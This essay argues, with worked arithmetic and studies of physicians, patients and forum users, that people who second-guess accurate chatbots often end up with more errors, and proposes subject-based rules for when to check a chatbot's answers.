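Suppose a user asks a chatbot yes-or-no questions and overrides 20 of its answers. If the user is right in 8 of those cases, the overrides correct 8 errors. The chatbot was right in the other 12, so the overrides also introduce 12 errors, leaving the user with 4 more than if they had accepted every answer. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

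Even a user who is fairly good at spotting errors can fail this test. Take someone who overrides 60 per cent of a chatbot's wrong answers and only 10 per cent of its right ones. Over 100 yes-or-no questions, the result depends on how good the chatbot is:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Errors if the user accepts everything | Errors after overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
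| 80% | 12 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 98% | 1.2 | 9.8 | 2 | 10.6 |

The user's judgement is equally good in every row, but it stops helping once the chatbot is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. Someone who learned to second-guess a chatbot in 2023 may therefore be making their results worse by second-guessing a current one, even if they are still as good at spotting errors. The true effect may be larger, because a better model's remaining errors are often harder to spot.

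The count also gives all errors the same weight, however harmful they are. If the 20 overridden answers had told patients that they could wait, catching 8 emergencies would easily justify 12 needless trips to hospital. Overriding an answer is also less risky when a question has more than two options, because a user who replaces one wrong answer with another is no worse off.

Physicians' decisions in one experiment follow the same pattern as the invented user's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. CORA is a program that looks up medical texts and runs on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

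The physicians would have done better still by copying CORA, which was right 87.5 per cent of the time. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians went against CORA in 92 of these and were right in 31 and wrong in 61, so they made 30 more errors than if they had always accepted its answer.

Looking at the sources helped physicians choose when to go against CORA's answer, but they were still right less than half the time when they did. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they were right in 8 of the 36 cases where they went against it. When they thought none did, they were right in 23 of 56.

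These questions came from published tests and may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about more recent cases, CORA scored 62.2 per cent with a Llama 4 model. The same scepticism might have helped physicians there, but Chanda and colleagues did not test them on those questions.

### What one failure shows

Psychologists studied people's reluctance to rely on computer forecasts well before ChatGPT. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

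An algorithm's mistake is a reason to avoid it in similar cases, because a program that never changes will repeat the mistake whenever the same case comes up, while a person may learn from it. But the algorithm's better record already includes its mistakes, so they don't justify choosing the worse forecaster overall.

One error should count for less after a long run of right answers. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good at tax questions, with an error rate of 5 per cent, or poor at them, with a rate of 30 per cent. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is poor rises from 50 to 86 per cent. If it gives 20 right answers and then a wrong one, the chance that it is poor is only about 1 per cent. New users therefore have good reason to be put off by an early mistake, while experienced users have much less. In both cases, a mistake about tax reveals little about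 how well the chatbot translates Spanish.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included making estimates about an image and predicting the popularity of songs. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

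The two results are compatible if people start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Later work is mixed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises earlier studies that variously found aversion, appreciation or neither, and reports growing evidence that people use a machine's advice as much as a person's.

The trust people report can also differ from how they act. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot almost a full standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ significantly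 between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

The chatbot may have been rated higher partly because it wrote more, about 525 words per conversation compared with about 65 for the human advisers. Nobody in this experiment was wrong to trust or distrust, because there was no correct amount to give. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that only ask people whether they trust AI.

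### Reacting to the label

The label on financial advice seems to affect how people judge it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label, both for overall quality and for how well it fitted the person's situation.

The higher rating for quality is partly reasonable, because someone who can't judge financial advice has to rely on its source, and experts usually know more than strangers. The rating for fit is harder to defend, because a reader can see from the text whether advice accounts for a person's debts and income.

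People do respond to evidence of performance. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reexamined data from a study that had concluded that patients always prefer a human provider to an AI one. Patients preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and those who learned that the AI had the better record clearly preferred the AI. Their distrust was therefore partly a default for when the records were equal, which is a much smaller mistake than ignoring a better record.

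### Doctors who score below the AI they consult

In the first well-known trial, doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and half only the usual resources. Graders marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. If the doctors had always been able to tell good advice from bad, they would have done at least as well with GPT-4 as it did alone.

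Many of the physicians probably never saw answers as good as the ones that scored 92 per cent, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs for GPT-4 over several rounds. The trial therefore doesn't show how much good advice the physicians rejected and how much they never obtained. GPT-4 also didn't have to interview a patient, because human clinicians had already organised the cases into summaries.

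A later trial supports the view that how physicians used the model was a large part of the problem. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians paste each whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The model gave its own assessment and could then list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who wrote their own answer first scored 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the paper's main results (the abstract gives 90), which was not significantly better than either group.

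Newer models have not closed the gap by themselves. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. In an April 2026 trial using GPT-5.4, they gave 101 physicians six of these cases each. Physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. Adding all its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's.

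Leaving out a suggestion isn't always a mistake. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model can freely list every textbook test, while physicians spread tests over several visits and limit those unlikely to find anything. Scoring systems that punish omissions more than extra tests therefore favour the model. This objection partly applies to Wu and colleagues' study, whose specialists rated medical harm and ignored cost. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the specialists had judged the omitted steps appropriate for that patient. Wu and colleagues also tried penalising long answers, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

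Doctors also undervalue AI systems that aren't chatbots. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment in which an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately, by one common measure, than 78 per cent of 227 radiologists. Access to the model did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The researchers found that the radiologists gave its readings too little weight, and called this automation neglect. The model helped most when the radiologist was unsure and its prediction was confident.

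None of this is a reason for professionals to work without AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, but they outperformed people working without AI in 85 per cent of studies. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 in which clinicians usually diagnosed better with a language model than without one, although journals may be more likely to publish favourable results.

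### How often the alternative is wrong

People who reject a chatbot's answer have to rely on something else, which may be worse. In the British experiment with imagined symptoms, people who used a web search or their own knowledge chose the right course of action no more often than people who used a chatbot. Doctors are a much better alternative, but they also make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that doctors outside hospitals misdiagnose or fail to diagnose about 5 per cent of the American adults they see each year, or around 12 million people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians without AI advice made highly variable and often poor decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

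The alternative to a chatbot may also be doing nothing. Wu and colleagues tested this option and found that it could cause severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 per cent for the AI systems. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because a doctor had already thought each case worth sending to a specialist, whereas doing nothing is often the best treatment for a mild cold. But someone who would otherwise wait three months for a specialist should compare the chatbot's error rate with the harm of waiting, rather than with a perfect doctor's record.

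### Errors in the answer key

A chatbot's apparent mistake may be the user's own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed on several more, because its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. The researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected them, the agent's answers proved right in every such case.

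The researchers describe rechecking only the apparent failures, so they could have missed mistakes that the agent and an expert shared. This is unlikely to have mattered much, because the answers were numbers that nobody could easily guess, and two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number. A shared mistake is more plausible where an expert had used AI to solve the problem, as some had.

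Most people who think they have caught a chatbot in an error have no expert to check their own answer. Suppose a user gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the chatbot gets 98 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 7 questions, and the chatbot will be right on about 5 of those. A user who blames the chatbot for every disagreement will think it is wrong about 7 per cent of the time, more than three times its real error rate. Testing a chatbot can therefore make people distrust it more, even when it is more accurate than they are.

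The same mistake is much less likely with a weaker model. Here is how many of the 50 problems each agent solved when it could search the web:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so small differences between agents mean little. But some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Two of these agents, for instance, applied formulas that hold in five dimensions unchanged to a problem in four. A physicist whose calculation disagrees with GLM 5.3's should probably suspect GLM 5.3 first, but has good reason to recheck their own work if it disagrees with GPT-6 Astra's. It would be a mistake to conclude from the last row that AI can't do physics, because the agent in the first row can.

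### The reasons people give

Most people who distrust chatbots give roughly the right kind of reason. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. The models classed 31 per cent as expressing trust, 26 per cent as expressing distrust and 1 per cent as expressing both. Among the posts with some distrust, about 88 per cent mentioned unreliability, 66 per cent mentioned incompetence and 16 per cent suggested that AI had harmful intentions. The figures for the less common categories are less certain, because the human annotators agreed less about them and the models had trouble identifying them.

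Unreliability is a good reason for distrust in principle, because users need to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, but the evidence for it is often weak. The most common basis for both trust and distrust was personal experience, and few people have checked enough answers of one kind to estimate an error rate. Some of the complaints aren't about wrong answers. One post that annotators classed as distrust complains that GPT-4 takes forever and then returns an error message. That is a reason to have another tool available, but it doesn't affect whether to believe GPT-4 when it does reply.

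Another post asks whether most of ChatGPT's answers might be wrong without anyone noticing, because people are so amazed by its speed. This is a better reason for distrust, since personal experience would miss such errors. Personal experience also reveals little about how a company trained its model or who pays the company. A user who has received only correct answers may therefore still distrust the chatbot too little on a subject where the company has an interest.

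The posts are also out of date as evidence about current chatbots. Many are about GPT-4. A user who gave up on it in 2023 because it misread simple instructions had a good reason then, but would need to try a current model, or look at current tests, before concluding that it has the same fault.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of German doctors training in general practice, reports that most had come across hallucinations, including contradictions and fabricated references. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three admitted that a chatbot's output had nearly influenced them too much. Their experience justifies looking up every reference, which takes little time, but it doesn't justify ignoring a diagnosis they hadn't thought of, because they can check it against the patient's symptoms and test results.

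### A simple rule for people who can't tell

Someone who favours general caution could accept all this and still object that it asks too much. Few people know which model they are using, how it scored on the latest test or whether the answer they got is wrong. A simple rule, such as never acting on a chatbot's answer about medicines until a pharmacist or a leaflet confirms it, requires knowing none of this. People can also follow it when they are tired, and teach it to their children.

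Evidence suggests that judging case by case is hard even for experts. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The results of the treatment showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. AI Consilium also cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system showed a visual explanation. A rule that applies before anyone reads the answer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer is.

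The objection is good, but it doesn't justify general distrust. If people can't tell good answers from bad ones, they should stop choosing which answers to override. They can instead accept every answer or check every answer, depending on the stakes. The cautious user is therefore right to check answers about medicines, but doesn't need to check answers about pancakes.

People who always check a chatbot's answers can still use its good suggestions, although checking takes some effort. If they never ask, they lose those suggestions and are left with whatever they would have done otherwise.

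People can make a rule of checking easy enough to keep by basing it on the subject instead of a feeling of doubt. The cook might decide to check anything about medicines and nothing about recipes. The rule also needs to cover what to do when the chatbot's answer doesn't match the source used to check it, because either could be wrong. If a leaflet doesn't mention ibuprofen but the chatbot warns against taking it with warfarin, the cook can hold off on the ibuprofen and phone the pharmacist in the morning, since following a mistaken warning would only mean a night with a headache.
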